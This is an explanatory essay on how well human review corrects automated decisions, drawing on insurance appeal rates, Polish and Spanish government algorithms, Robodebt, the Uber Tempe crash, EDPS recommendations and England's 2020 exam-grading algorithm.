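American health insurance has some of the clearest figures on appeals. They cover decisions by people as well as by software, so they measure what appeals achieve in general. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025), from the health research organisation KFF, covers private plans for older and disabled Americans. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to approve treatment in advance, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals.

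Out of 1,000 refusals, then, people appealed 117 and won about 96. The other 883 stood without review. People probably appeal their strongest cases, and doctors often add information missing from the first request, so the unappealed refusals were surely wrong less often. But if even a quarter of them were wrong, about 220 people were wrongly refused, more than twice as many as the appeals helped.

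Staff who check every case seem to change far fewer decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support, and advisers could override it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that advisers changed fewer than 1% of classifications.

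Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. The EDPS cites an external audit that found officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases.

The 95% is hard to interpret without knowing how often VioGén was right. It means officers departed from the recommendation in 50 of every 1,000 cases. If VioGén was wrong in exactly those 50, the officers corrected every error. If it was wrong in 50 others, they missed every error and added 50 of their own. The Polish figure is more damning, because the advisers' working conditions would have kept the override rate low however accurate the algorithm was.

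The gap between 81.7% and less than 1% partly reflects different countries and kinds of decision, and probably also who chooses the cases for review. People who appeal know their own circumstances, think the decision is wrong, and can supply facts that the first decision-maker didn't have. An adviser who checks every classification sees mostly correct ones and may have little more than the data the algorithm used. A reviewer who reads the designer's last three years of invoices is much more useful to her than one who looks at the same score again.

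### Legitimacy and blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they make matters worse. The policies assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but the evidence suggests that they can't. The promise of a human check also makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can defend an inaccurate risk score by saying that the score is only advisory and that a trained employee makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee.

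The first step holds best for staff who see the algorithm's recommendation on every case. It fits the radiologists and the doctors who were given flawed advice, though the call workers in Allegheny County are a partial exception. It applies less to appeals, where the person affected brings new evidence.

The second step is a claim about politics, and it is harder to test because nobody can observe which algorithms an agency would have rejected without the promise of human oversight. Still, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes that promise as "quickly becoming the default answer" in American policy on government AI, in both a White House framework and emerging state laws.

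Madeleine Elish calls the employee who takes the blame a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she writes that the moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

The death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 is a common example. An Uber test car was driving itself when it hit her, and the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators criticised the driver for not paying attention and Uber for not doing enough to make sure she supervised the car. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors decided not to charge the company.

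She was partly to blame because she neglected her duties, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that Bainbridge had warned about decades earlier.

Office staff can end up in a similar position, as Australia's Robodebt scheme shows. Between 2016 and 2019, the government compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two didn't match. It often assumed that people had earned their annual income evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including those when she had no job.

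The EDPS reports that employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices but processed many without a proper check, because management's targets rewarded volume. Checking the same averaged figure more carefully wouldn't have helped much, because the reviewer needed payslips, which show when the person earned the money.

In this case, blame eventually reached ministers and senior officials, whom a royal commission criticised in 2023. The government had already agreed to refund hundreds of thousands of debts. But holding senior people responsible took years and a public inquiry, and most automated decisions never lead to one.

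### Conditions for a review that works

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this criticism. In its 2025 report, it warns against relying on human oversight to make up for a defective system and against using supervisors as scapegoats. The EDPS still thinks oversight can work under the right conditions, and it starts from the four set out by Sterz and colleagues.

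Several of its proposals concern what reviewers need from their employer: enough time for each case, training that includes examples of the system's failures, and confidence that nobody will punish them for an override. The Polish advisers lacked most of this. A bank could meet these conditions fairly cheaply by telling loan officers how many minutes they may spend on a review and by not counting reversals against them.

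Good conditions for individual reviewers may not be enough if the organisation's interests conflict with fairness. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending saw recommendations either from an AI designed to reduce bias or from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. Bank staff who review their own bank's refusals are likely to favour the bank to some extent too.

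Other proposals try to make the reviewer more independent of the software. She could record her own judgement before she sees the system's answer, or two people could assess the case separately. Airports already use a technique similar to the planted errors that Yin and colleagues proposed. Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screener whether she spotted them.

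These measures cost money. If a careful review takes a loan officer 20 minutes, reviewing 10,000 refusals takes about 3,300 hours, or roughly two full-time employees for a year. Having two people assess each case separately doubles that. The bank may reasonably object that it bought the software to avoid this expense.

Checking a sample is the cheaper option. The EDPS warns that it comes too late for people the decision has already harmed, and that it may leave errors in the cases nobody selects. But a sample can help people outside it if the bank looks for the cause of each error. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 refusals are wrong. Careful reviewers who check 200 at random should find about ten. If eight of those ten involve freelancers whose irregular income the software misread, about 400 of the 500 wrong refusals probably have the same cause. The bank can then reassess every freelancer it refused,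 including the designer, even if she never complained.

The EDPS also wants regular external audits, public information about whether oversight is genuine or symbolic, and a route to court. Drawing on work by Johann Laux, it suggests that organisations should have to justify using an automated system at all. Green goes further and would require a government agency to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and to produce evidence that any planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval.

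They differ mainly on where to put the effort. Improving individual review makes sense when the software is usually right and sometimes gets an unusual case wrong, like that of the designer with her irregular income, but it does little when the method itself is flawed.

After exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, standardised grades with an algorithm that relied on schools' past results. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS notes that Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Individual appeals would have taken months, with university places at stake, and would have treated each lowered grade as an exception, although the algorithm lowered grades by design. After days of protest, the government dropped the algorithm and let students use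 their teachers' grades, whether or not they had appealed.
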